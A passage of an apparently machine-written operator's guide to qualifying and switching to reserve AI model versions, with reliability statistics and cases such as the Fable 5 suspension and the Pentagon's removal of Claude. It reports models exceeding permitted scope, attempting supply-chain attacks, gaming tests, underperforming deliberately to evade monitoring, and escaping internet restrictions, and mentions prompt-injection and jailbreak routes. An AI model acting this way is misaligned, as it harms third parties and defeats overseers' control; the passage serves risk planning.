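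Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and says the company also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had learned that checking, reporting and fixing flaws was now slower than finding them. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but said that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

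Later that month Anthropic nevertheless released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards, and the bypass that led to its suspension came to light soon afterwards. Vetted partners had spent two months looking for flaws, but their work had not settled whether those safeguards would hold. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. It still restricts the later *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted organisations.

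OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the summer while it strengthened the safeguards. On 3 September it gave the model to business users in Daybreak, its programme for approved testers, and said that ChatGPT users would follow, except those on the free and cheapest paid plans, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. A small group of testers was to get the advanced security functions first, followed by a wider group of defenders, but OpenAI didn't give the size of either group. The lessons it published in *Path to Astra* came from tests before release. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the safeguards to obstruct more legitimate work at launch than it wanted in the long run.

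Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first only for vetted organisations in its Fairwind programme, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies among those the programme serves, but doesn't say how many organisations received Argon. Two weeks later Google opened the model to paying developers, businesses and subscribers. By then it had results from its own engineers, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Google said that Argon had increased agents' code submissions by more than 35% and reduced *rollbacks*, or withdrawals of changes already made, by nearly a third. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show what the Fairwind partners learned.

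An operator can learn something from these early stages about whether a model is useful and how its developer handles problems. It can't use them to estimate a failure rate for its own work, because the first users were mostly looking for security flaws and may have used the model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos users do. An operator adopting Fable would therefore still need to begin by replaying its own past tasks, however long others had used Mythos.

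## Deciding whether an older version deserves trust

Running a function on the previous generation of a model makes sense only if the older version is safer for that function, and age alone doesn't make it safer. Before relying on an older version, an operator has to decide what to trust it to do, and on what evidence.

An operator *trusts* a version with a function if the operator has good evidence that the version, with the permissions and supervision it will have in that function, won't do more harm than the operator can repair. The same version may deserve trust with customer service but not with payments. Researchers in AI control, who look for safeguards that work even against a misaligned model, often use the word more narrowly, for a model they consider too weak to carry out a harmful plan unnoticed. Such weakness is one reason to trust an older version. Others are a long record of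 use and more thorough study by outsiders. A version may have one of these without the others, so the operator needs separate evidence for each.

### The statistics of a clean record

The rule for how long a stage must last also works in reverse. If a version has completed n tasks without a failure, a failure rate of 3/n or more would have had at least a 95% chance of producing one by now. For large n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore:

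upper bound ≈ 3/n

Suppose the operator in our example has run an older version on 200 million tasks, equal to its entire workload for 200 days, without a serious failure. A new model has completed 100,000 tasks.

| | Older version | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free tasks | 200 million | 100,000 |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 1.5 in 100 million | 3 in 100,000 |
| Failures at that rate, at a million tasks a day | One in 67 days | 30 a day |
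| Chance of completing the next million tasks without a failure | 99.5% | 9% |

No language model gets 200 million tasks right, so "serious failure" has to mean something narrow, such as releasing a payment to a blocked account. With three such failures in 200 million tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.9 in 100 million, still more than 700 times lower than the newcomer's. The newcomer may still be the better model, because even a perfect model would have a bound of 3 in 100,000 after 100,000 tasks.

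The last row uses a formula from Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate, a system that has completed n tasks without failure has an n/(n + m) chance of completing m more without failure. (The paper counts hours instead of tasks.) A clean run therefore gives only even odds of another run of the same length, which is 200 days for the older version.

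An observer with good reasons to expect reliability can claim more, but much of that claim comes from the expectation. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure has to believe in the million hours almost from the start. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies similar calculations to neural networks, with the assessor's starting belief expressed as a number. If an operator writes down its own starting belief, colleagues can at least dispute that specific belief.

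### When a clean record misleads

The calculation holds only if future tasks resemble past ones. With this operator's mix of work, 200 million tasks include only 2 million code changes, so the bound for code is 1.5 in a million. If one code change in 1,000 affects access rights, the record contains 2,000 such changes and their bound is 0.15%. The operator therefore has the least evidence about the work that could do the most damage. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing safety-relevant machine learning, estimates a separate failure probability for each situation, and an operator can do the same with its own logs.

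The relevant experience for a crisis such as a bank run is the number of bank runs the version has been through, which may be zero. Use in other settings doesn't substitute for that experience. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to convert one site's failure rate into another's. So a supplier's assurance that a version has handled billions of requests for other customers is weak evidence that it will screen for fraud reliably at this company.

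The bound also holds only if staff noticed every serious failure. If they notice only one in ten, the bound rises tenfold, to 1.5 in 10 million. If a faulty code change can take 90 days to come to light, the latest 90 days of the record don't count yet, which leaves 1.1 million code changes and a bound of 2.7 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that faster computers had made very long test runs feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the means of judging the results. An operator that uses one model to mark another's work should have the same doubt about the model doing the marking.

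Finally, the version must not behave differently when the stakes are highest. The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes would have perfect records until they turned against people. A system with no hidden aim can also fail suddenly after a good record. Littlewood and Strigini noted that US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

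A cautious way to handle doubtful assumptions is to suppose that the system fails whenever one of them is false. If an operator thinks there is a 1% chance that a version has an aim it would act on in a crisis, the operator should plan for at least a 1% chance of failure in a crisis. Seeing the version complete ten times as many tasks without a problem would barely change that figure.

Britain's nuclear industry dealt with the problem by capping reliability claims. Under the guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. With that cap, the older version's 200 million tasks would support no stronger a claim than the newcomer's 100,000. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini stressed that they had never proposed a universal limit themselves, because what one can claim depends on the system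 and the evidence. A cap still makes sense for functions where a situation nobody has seen before could ruin the operator.

### Study by outsiders

Independent study can reveal faults that ordinary use doesn't. To rely on it, the operator needs tests of the same version, in a similar set-up, by people who didn't build it. The operator also needs a list of the faults they found and whether anyone fixed them.

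More time for testing helps an operator decide whether to trust a version, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) illustrates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent and kept testing it after release. It found two security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, it combined them with another kind of attack and got past the product's protections about half the time. An operator that relied on CAISI's first assessment would have been wrongly reassured.

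People have had more time to make such discoveries about an older version, but they haven't necessarily studied it more. Judging by its list of publications, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, has mostly tested models that were new at the time. Study can even make an old version less secure, because if researchers publish a flaw and the developer fixes it only in the new version, attackers know what to try on the old one.

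### Limited capabilities

Some operators trust an older version because it isn't capable enough to do the worst harm. Evidence for this has to come from tests in which the version failed despite having good tools, a large budget and every encouragement to succeed.

AISI's Zero Energy, a simulated attack on a company network, is one such test. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A setup error gave both Astra models more initial access than AISI intended, so the comparison is fair only if Sol had the same advantage.

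Sol is far from harmless. The security company Irregular tests models against software and hardware currently on sale. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and 15% of the medium ones, while Astra succeeded on 63% and 30%. An operator could conclude that Sol is less likely than Astra to break into a system, but not that it is incapable of doing so.

A version that fails a capability test may still be able to pass it later. AISI has found that agents' measured capability changes when testers let them use more computing power, so an old version could become more dangerous if its operator gives it more computing power or better tools. A model may also hide what it can do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. An older,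 weaker version is probably worse at this, which is a modest reason to trust it more.

An older model's weakness protects only against harms that take skill, and releasing a fraudulent payment takes none. Weakness can also make the model less useful as a code reviewer, because a model that can't plan an attack may also be unable to spot one.

### What an older version shares with its successor

Successive versions from one developer usually belong to one lineage, so they can share flaws. Returning to the older version removes a flaw the upgrade introduced, but not one that both versions inherited.

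Suppose the operator's new fraud screener has learned to release suspicious payments if the customer adds a confident explanation. The previous version ignores such explanations and would hold 100 fraudulent payments a day that the new one releases. Switching back stops this loss at once. OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 worked the same way, because the earlier version was less sycophantic.

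Suppose that both the new and old versions learned from the same outdated web pages that a certain type of account can't receive money from abroad. Criminals discover the mistake and get 100 payments a day past the new version. If the operator switches to the old version, the criminals still get 100 a day through, and the operator also takes on the old version's other weaknesses. Staff may stop looking for the cause because they think they have removed it. The operator instead needs a corrected instruction, a model of another lineage or a human check.

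The Decoder reports a real case that looks much more like the second example. AISI counted how often five models used shortcuts or forbidden actions to pass its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. If the later models had about as many runs, chance could explain the differences among the three, so going back a generation or two would offer no clear improvement. Two Anthropic models did so in 9.1% and 7.8% of runs, which suggests that changing lineage would reduce the problem but not solve it.

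An operator can check whether the older version shares the current version's flaws by replaying the failed tasks on it before switching. If the current version made 400 serious mistakes last quarter and the older one repeats 260 of them, switching would have prevented at most 140. Mistakes that only the older version makes would reduce that gain.

If the developer repairs an inherited flaw by training the older version further, the result is a new version, and the operator can't simply carry over the older version's record. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that only a long run without trouble can restore confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer methods that give some credit for safe operation before a change, on the assumption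 that the change was an improvement. The regressions Xu and Wu measured show that this assumption is risky for language models.

A developer's good history also supports only a modest claim. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that had succeeded n times out of n. For someone with no other information, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four sound generations, that probability is five in six, and even this assumes the generations are comparable.

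### Evidence on which generation is safer

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues at AISI, 2026) provides evidence in favour of older versions. It reports on simulated security tests of OpenAI's models in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be open by accident. In 29% of runs, Astra went beyond its permitted targets and tried to get malicious code into an outside project. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the first two figures as 29.2% and 6.3%.

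These rates don't predict what an operator would see. The researchers switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour, which makes the rates higher than in normal service. On the other hand, some runs ended before the model had finished what it was attempting. Astra also mentioned signs of a simulation in its written reasoning more often than the older models did, which may explain part of the increase, but Souly and colleagues couldn't say how much. GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios than the others, so its rate of zero is less reassuring. Fifty clean runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of 6%.

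Better instructions may help as much as an older version. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The share of runs with the most serious actions fell about sixfold, from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Over the whole test, the rates for Astra and Sol differed by a factor of just under five.

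OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports on a test that the company built after the attack on Hugging Face. Astra never left its permitted scope, as in the exercise that *Path to Astra* describes, while Sol without safeguards did so in 48% of cases. OpenAI also simulated 54,218 of its internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that monitors flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for more serious misbehaviour. At those rates, the illustrative operator's 10,000 daily code changes would produce about 6 flags with Astra and 13 with Sol. But monitors flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

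Both sets of results could be right. Most of OpenAI's simulated work was ordinary coding, while AISI gave its models a problem that many attempts had already failed to solve. Astra may stay within bounds more reliably in routine work and less reliably when it is stuck. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and its system card, the safety document published with the model, acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results show.

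Sol's lower rate in AISI's simulations doesn't mean it is safe outside them. In an earlier AISI exercise, agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to Sol, which was running without its filters.

Newer models have a clearer advantage against deliberate misuse. Astra refused more forbidden requests than Sol in OpenAI's cyber tests, and it is better at resisting *prompt injections* (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads), according to the company's safety overview. OpenAI also tests Astra against *jailbreaks*, or ways around a model's safeguards, that testers found in earlier periods. Attackers have had longer to look for jailbreaks that work on Sol, and a version with fixed weights doesn't learn from their attempts. Attack methods also improve.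 In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work on many requests, even against the best-defended systems. Developers couldn't have trained their earlier models to resist this specific technique, although they can still add new filters around those models.

Evidence from 2025 doesn't clearly show whether a model's age affects how far it can be trusted. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily went along with requests for help with terrorist attacks and bioweapons, while the reasoning model o3 did much better. But GPT-4.1 and o3 came out in the same month, so age can't explain the difference between them. Anthropic's Claude 4 models were newer still, yet certain jailbreaks worked better on them than on OpenAI's models.

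Bad intentions may also be easier to detect in an older version. OpenAI says that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The company has added monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and an operator that keeps Sol in reserve should ask whether the same monitoring covers Sol.

On this evidence, the newer version is the better choice where strangers can reach the model, as in customer service. There is some reason to prefer the older version for difficult agent work with broad access, but tighter instructions and permissions may help more. The operator in this example could keep an older version as a code reviewer without internet access, and put current filters in front of any reserve model that answers customers.

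### A qualification record

A *qualification record* states the operator's reasons for trusting a reserve version with one function. It should be specific enough for someone who wasn't involved to see when those reasons no longer hold. For a fraud-screening reserve, it might look like this.

| Entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Version and set-up | One number for the exact version, prompt, tools, filters and routing |
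| Function and limits | Screens small payments; can hold money but not send it |
| Main reason for trust | Long record of use; no claim that the version is too weak to do harm |
| Record of use | 20 million payments, none released to a blocked account; staff caught 90% of planted cases; upper bound 1.7 in 10 million |
| Situations missing from the record | Bank runs; most foreign currencies |
| Outside tests | Who tested which version, when and with what tools; which flaws remain |
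| Capability tests | What the version could and couldn't do, and with what budget |
| Flaws shared with the current version | Repeats 260 of its last 400 serious mistakes |
| Approval | The head of payments and one person from outside the team |

The bound allows for the failures that staff miss. It is 3 divided by 90% of 20 million.

Every entry needs an expiry date, because an operator that waits for evidence of a problem may not see any until the reserve is already in use. Tests against attackers go out of date fastest. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The illustrative operator might repeat its attack tests every three months, and sooner if a much stronger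 model becomes available to criminals. It might renew the record of use once a year, after checking that the mix of payments hasn't changed. These intervals are judgements, since no study shows which are best.

Some events should cancel the qualification at once:

- Someone changes any part of the set-up, and the new combination hasn't passed the gates.
- The reserve or another version of its lineage has a serious failure that nobody can explain. The operator can restore the qualification if it finds the cause and a replay shows that the reserve doesn't share it.
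- A new attack gets past the reserve's safeguards.
- An audit shows that staff or the marking software missed serious failures, so the record was never as clean as it looked.
- The function gains new permissions or takes on a new kind of task.

A version removed from reserve for one function needn't be removed for the others. A jailbreak that works through customers' messages would disqualify a version as a customer-service reserve, but that version could keep reviewing internal code that no customer can touch.

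## Keeping a reserve version usable and switching to it

A qualification record shows that a reserve version was fit for its function when the operator last tested it. To take over at short notice, the version also needs computers to run on, prompts and connections that still work, and people who know how to make the switch.

### Three levels of readiness

A *working reserve* already does some of the function's live work. An *idle reserve* is running and can answer at once, but gets only test tasks. A *stored reserve* is a saved file of weights that someone has to load before it can run. The times in this table are illustrative.

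| | Working reserve | Idle reserve | Stored reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take over | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Days to weeks |
| Capacity needed beforehand | Enough for the whole function, partly in daily use | Enough for the whole function, all of it unused | Storage only, but the operator must find computers later |
| What decays meanwhile | Staff's experience of running it at full load | Prompts, tool connections, passwords and staff knowledge | All of these, plus the software that runs the weights and its security patches |

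An idle reserve becomes less usable mainly because people keep improving the set-up around the current model and forget the reserve. If a payments team adds a field to its records in March and the reserve's tools date from January, the reserve may fail on every record. Staff also lose their knowledge of the old version. A year after an upgrade, the only person who remembered that it confuses days and months may have left.

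Copying the weights is a small part of the delay in starting a stored reserve model. A trillion one-byte weights fill a terabyte, which takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte a second. It takes far longer to find enough suitable computers, install and patch the software that runs the model, restore its filters and test the result.

Work piles up in the meantime. If the switch takes T hours and the reserve can then work at c times the rate at which new tasks arrive, it clears the backlog in:

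T / (c − 1) hours

Suppose the illustrative operator needs six hours to switch everything, and 250,000 tasks build up in that time. A reserve that processes tasks 10% faster than they arrive needs 60 hours to clear the backlog, and one that processes them 50% faster needs 12. A reserve with just enough capacity for an ordinary day never clears it.

Unused capacity costs money every day, so the operator should keep a working reserve only where delay does serious harm, such as in fraud screening. Code changes can wait, so an idle reserve would be enough for them, and a stored one may be enough for routine changes.

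### Reserves on someone else's computers

Most operators rent access to a model and never hold its weights, so the developer decides whether to keep the reserve version running, which filters to apply, how many requests to accept and when to retire it.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In its schedule from early 2026, the earliest possible retirement dates for active models were about a year after release. Customers got just over six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 and exactly 60 days for Claude Haiku 3.

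Sixty days' notice of a retirement is too short to qualify a new reserve for sensitive work. The illustrative operator could need 300 days for the 10% stage of code changes alone. It should therefore choose its next reserve, and have access to it, before the developer announces a retirement. Anthropic closes a model to new customers once it has set a retirement date, and all requests to the model fail after that date.

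In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes it possible to bring a model back, but the commitment gives customers no right to use it. Anthropic would have to assign computers to the model, and it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. The commitment would also end if the company closed, which is one of the events a reserve should cover.

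Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot, and to companies on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company did not promise to do the same for other models.

An operator that downloads an open model's weights can keep running the model whatever the developer does. But it has to provide its own computers, filters and security patches, and a government can still forbid it to use the model. After the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint suggested that companies consider mixing leading, older and open models and running some of them on their own machines, according to IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*.

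A contract can improve a rented reserve by guaranteeing longer notice, enough capacity for the whole function, and a warning before the developer changes the filters. The operator should also check that the reserve's terms suit the function. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to detect misuse. Microsoft removed Fable from an internal tool because this retention conflicted with its rule against keeping such data. A company with a similar rule couldn't use Fable as a reserve.

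### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a US government order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models in service.

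On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds returned shortly afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, so buying the same model through a second host would not have helped.

If the illustrative operator had moved all its work to Fable on the day of release, it would have had to place about 18 million tasks elsewhere during the suspension. If it had followed the six stages for a new version, it would still have been replaying past tasks after three days and would have lost only some testing time.

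The case shows that an older version from the same developer can be a good reserve when an order names only the newest models. Customers could send their requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The switch was easy because anyone who had used Opus the week before still had working prompts and staff who knew the model. It would have been harder after a year of relying on Fable. Anthropic's two statements give no figures on how many customers switched or how well Opus did their work.

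The reserve version stayed available partly because the government's order named two specific models. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so an order against any model with that ability could have removed the older version and two rival lineages as well.

### Opus 4.8 as an everyday substitute

Opus 4.8 also answers requests while Fable is running normally. When Fable's filters flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's applications can pass it to an Opus model and tell the user. Willison reported that the company agreed, in the week of Fable's release, to handle flagged requests about AI development in the same visible way. Opus 4.8 also answers some flagged security requests sent to the newer Opus 5 and 5.5.

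Companies that build on Fable have to turn this substitution on, and only a refusal by the filters triggers it, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. It isn't a general reserve, because if Fable is overloaded or its servers fail, the customer gets an error and needs its own software to switch models. If the customer has reached its request limit on the substitute, the refusal stands.

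An operator therefore has to estimate how much work the substitute will receive. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* gives Anthropic's early figure of fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable refused about 35% of tasks in one test of long agent work, and sometimes switched to Opus mid-task. If the operator in the example gave Fable its 10,000 daily code changes, the substitute might receive 500 at the lower rate and 3,500 at the higher one. The filter that Anthropic added before Fable's return also flags more harmless coding work than the old one.

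The filters check files and search results as well as the user's message, so an attacker might be able to plant text in either that sends a task to the older model, whose weaknesses have been public for longer. Operators should log every switch and investigate sudden increases.

OpenAI announced a pause in September 2026 after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. It said it would stop other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Press reports don't make clear whether older models took over any of that work, so they don't show whether a developer can fall back on older models for its own work.

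### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The US military's dispute with Anthropic covered the company and all its models, so an older version of Claude could not serve as a reserve. Until recently, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, on the "whoa moment" when Pentagon leaders realised they might have no alternative.

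On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to remove Anthropic's Claude. In March, Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, Air Force Times (2026) reported. Palantir's Maven, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven.

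Some staff went back to searching large data sets by hand in Excel. Others delayed switching because they were still building workflows with Claude, or because they expected the two sides to settle. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* attributes the difficulty more to people than to software, since replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes.

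By 10 September about 90% of the work had moved, Michael told reporters, and Maven had moved months earlier. He called relying on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). After a court ruling later that month, the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before (TVN24, *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*).

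The replacement took about seven months, longer than Hegseth allowed but much less than Saunders estimated. It is harder to tell whether the new models do the work as well as Claude did. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he had a policy to defend. In March a contractor had called Claude the best of the models and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers.

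The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the legal dispute continues. On 27 August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

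Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had still not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

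Part of the dispute was about how much control a developer keeps over a model it has supplied. Lin found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models in national security systems. The appeals court thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to block military work. If Lin is right, the lack of access may help explain how the military could keep using Claude for months after the break, while Fable's customers lost their model in an evening.

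### Airbus's return to earlier software

Airlines made a much faster switch in November 2025. On 28 November, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on A320-family aircraft running a recent software version. A month earlier, a JetBlue A320 had suddenly pitched down in flight. Airbus estimated that about 6,000 aircraft were at risk.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day. From the end of 29 November, no affected aircraft could carry passengers until its airline had dealt with the faulty computer. On most aircraft this meant reinstalling the previous software, which took two or three hours, while some older aircraft needed new hardware. Airbus reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

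The older and newer software belonged to the same family, as Opus 4.8 and Fable do, and the switch worked because the older version lacked the fault. Airlines also had an approved version, trained mechanics and an exact instruction. The earlier software fitted the same aircraft and controls, so nobody had to do the kind of rebuilding that Palantir did with Maven. An AI operator can get closer to this by saving each reserve's complete set-up and keeping it compatible with current records and tools. Airlines could also keep an aircraft on the ground while they worked on it, but an AI operator can't always take its system out of service.

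### The switchover plan

People who chose the current model have reasons to delay switching when it goes wrong, so the operator should decide in advance what will trigger a switch. Its plan for fraud screening might include these triggers.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 20% of requests fail for five minutes | Software switches to the reserve automatically |
| The developer or a government announces a withdrawal | The duty manager starts the switch the same day |
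| The model releases a payment to a blocked account | The duty manager holds payments and replays the case on the reserve before switching |
| The model deliberately exceeds its permissions | The duty manager cuts off every version of that lineage and moves the work to another lineage or to people |

The last two responses are slower because the reserve may share the fault. Switching immediately makes sense in an outage, because the worst result is that the reserve fails too.

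The duty manager needs a deputy, and both need the authority to switch to the reserve version without asking anyone. Joanna Chen, the security chief of the software company Dashlane, told IT Brew that a person will always be accountable when things go wrong, and that companies should know who that person is.

The plan should also list what the operator will stop doing if the reserve can't handle everything. Suppose the reserve can do 400,000 of the million daily tasks. It could screen all 100,000 payments and answer the 300,000 most urgent customer questions, such as those about missing money. Other customers would get a message with an expected waiting time, and code changes would wait.

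How to handle an unfinished task depends on what the model being replaced had already done. If it had only read information, the reserve can restart the task. If it had acted, say by issuing a refund, a person or program first has to find out what it did. Giving each refund a unique number lets the payment system reject a second attempt at the same refund.

The reserve may not receive all of the first model's work. When Opus takes over from Fable partway through a streamed answer, it receives the text so far but not Fable's reasoning or tool calls. If the operator suspects the first model of misconduct, the operator should withhold the text too, because it could mislead the reserve.

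Immediately after the switch, staff should test the reserve on tasks with known answers, including planted frauds. If it gets 300 out of 300 right, its failure rate on such tasks is probably below 1%. The test takes minutes and shows that the prompts and tools work, but it can miss rare failures, so staff should also check a sample of live decisions more closely than usual for the first few days.

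Before returning to the original model, the operator should know what went wrong, have evidence that the cause is gone, and have cleared the backlog. As with expanding a staged rollout, two people should approve the return, and work should go back in steps.

A model may behave differently when it returns to service. After Fable's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. An operator should therefore put a returning model through the gates again.

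### Drills

The operator can discover most kinds of decay by using the reserve regularly. An illustrative schedule might be:

| How often | Exercise | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Send each reserve 100 test tasks | Expired passwords, changed filters, a retired version |
| Every month | Give it 1% of live work for a day | Outdated prompts and tools |
| Every three months | Move a whole function to it for a day, then return | Too little capacity, lost or repeated tasks |
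| Every year | Repeat this without warning and without the usual experts | Missing instructions and unclear authority |

Each drill should measure the time from the order to switch to the first correct answer, and the speed and quality of the work. Customers may get worse answers from the older version during a drill. The operator can limit this harm by starting with small shares of traffic at quiet times, but at least one drill a year should cover a busy day.

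Some signs suggest that a reserve exists only on paper:

- Nobody can name the person who would order the switch at three in the morning.
- The request limit covers the daily tests but not the function's normal workload.
- The developer has announced the version's retirement, and nobody has chosen a successor.
- The instructions for switching are in a system that stops working when the current model does.
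- Every drill has stopped before the reserve did any live work.

### Switching during a crisis

A model may fail just when the organisation is least able to replace it. Suppose a bank run triples the number of payments to 300,000 a day, and the current fraud screener stops working. A reserve with capacity for 150,000 can screen only half of them. Holding the rest would normally be safe, but during a bank run it can spread the panic. The operator should size the reserve for the busiest day it expects, and decide beforehand which payments to release unscreened if that isn't enough.

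When a popular model goes down, its customers may all turn to the same few alternatives, so guaranteed capacity on a reserve model is worth much more than a right to use it. Staff may also be hard to reach. The Fable order, for example, arrived after five on a Friday afternoon. A plan for switching at such times should have few steps, printed instructions, a login that works without the company network, and a default action if nobody responds within, say, 15 minutes.

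Automatic switching helps when people are unavailable, but an attacker could overload the current model to trigger a switch to an older version that is easier to trick. The reserve therefore needs up-to-date filters before it takes live work, and every automatic switch should alert the security team.

The Pentagon had to replace Claude during a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set his deadline, and the military kept using Claude in its operations there. In an emergency, an organisation without a tested replacement is likely to keep using the model it has decided to remove. This dispute was about contract terms, but if a model had begun to pursue an unwanted aim, keeping it would mean depending on it in the kind of crisis that Christiano expected to trigger a collapse.

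For functions where that could be ruinous, the final reserve should work without AI models. The operator in the example could practise screening payments with its old rule-based software and its staff. If the software could safely decide half of an ordinary day's 100,000 payments, the staff would have barely enough capacity to handle the other 50,000, even if they did no other work.

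## What a portfolio costs to run

An operator pays for a second lineage and a reserve version every day, even though it may not need either for years. The two costs grow for different reasons.

| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
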